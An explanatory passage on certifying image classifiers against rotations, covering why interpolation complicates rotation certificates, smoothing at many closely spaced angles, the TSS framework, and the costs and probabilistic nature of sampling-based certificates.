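The calculation assumes that two changes in a row add up to one larger change, but interpolation breaks this assumption. Rotating a picture by 10° and then by 5° interpolates twice, so the result is blurrier than after a single 15° rotation. A proof can avoid this problem by smoothing over pixel noise instead. The defender certifies the picture against small noise at many closely spaced angles, then shows that every rotation in between differs from one of these pictures by less than the certified amount. For example, if the certified L2 radius is 0.5 and every intermediate rotation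 is within 0.4 of one of these pictures, the whole range is safe.

*TSS* (2020), short for transformation-specific smoothing, presents a general framework for such certificates and reports that it clearly outperforms earlier methods where any exist. Yang, Laurel and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing scales to larger datasets than their own method does. However, the defender can only estimate p from samples, so a certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The certificate also applies to the vote rather than to a single run of the network, and one prediction can take up to 10,000 runs.
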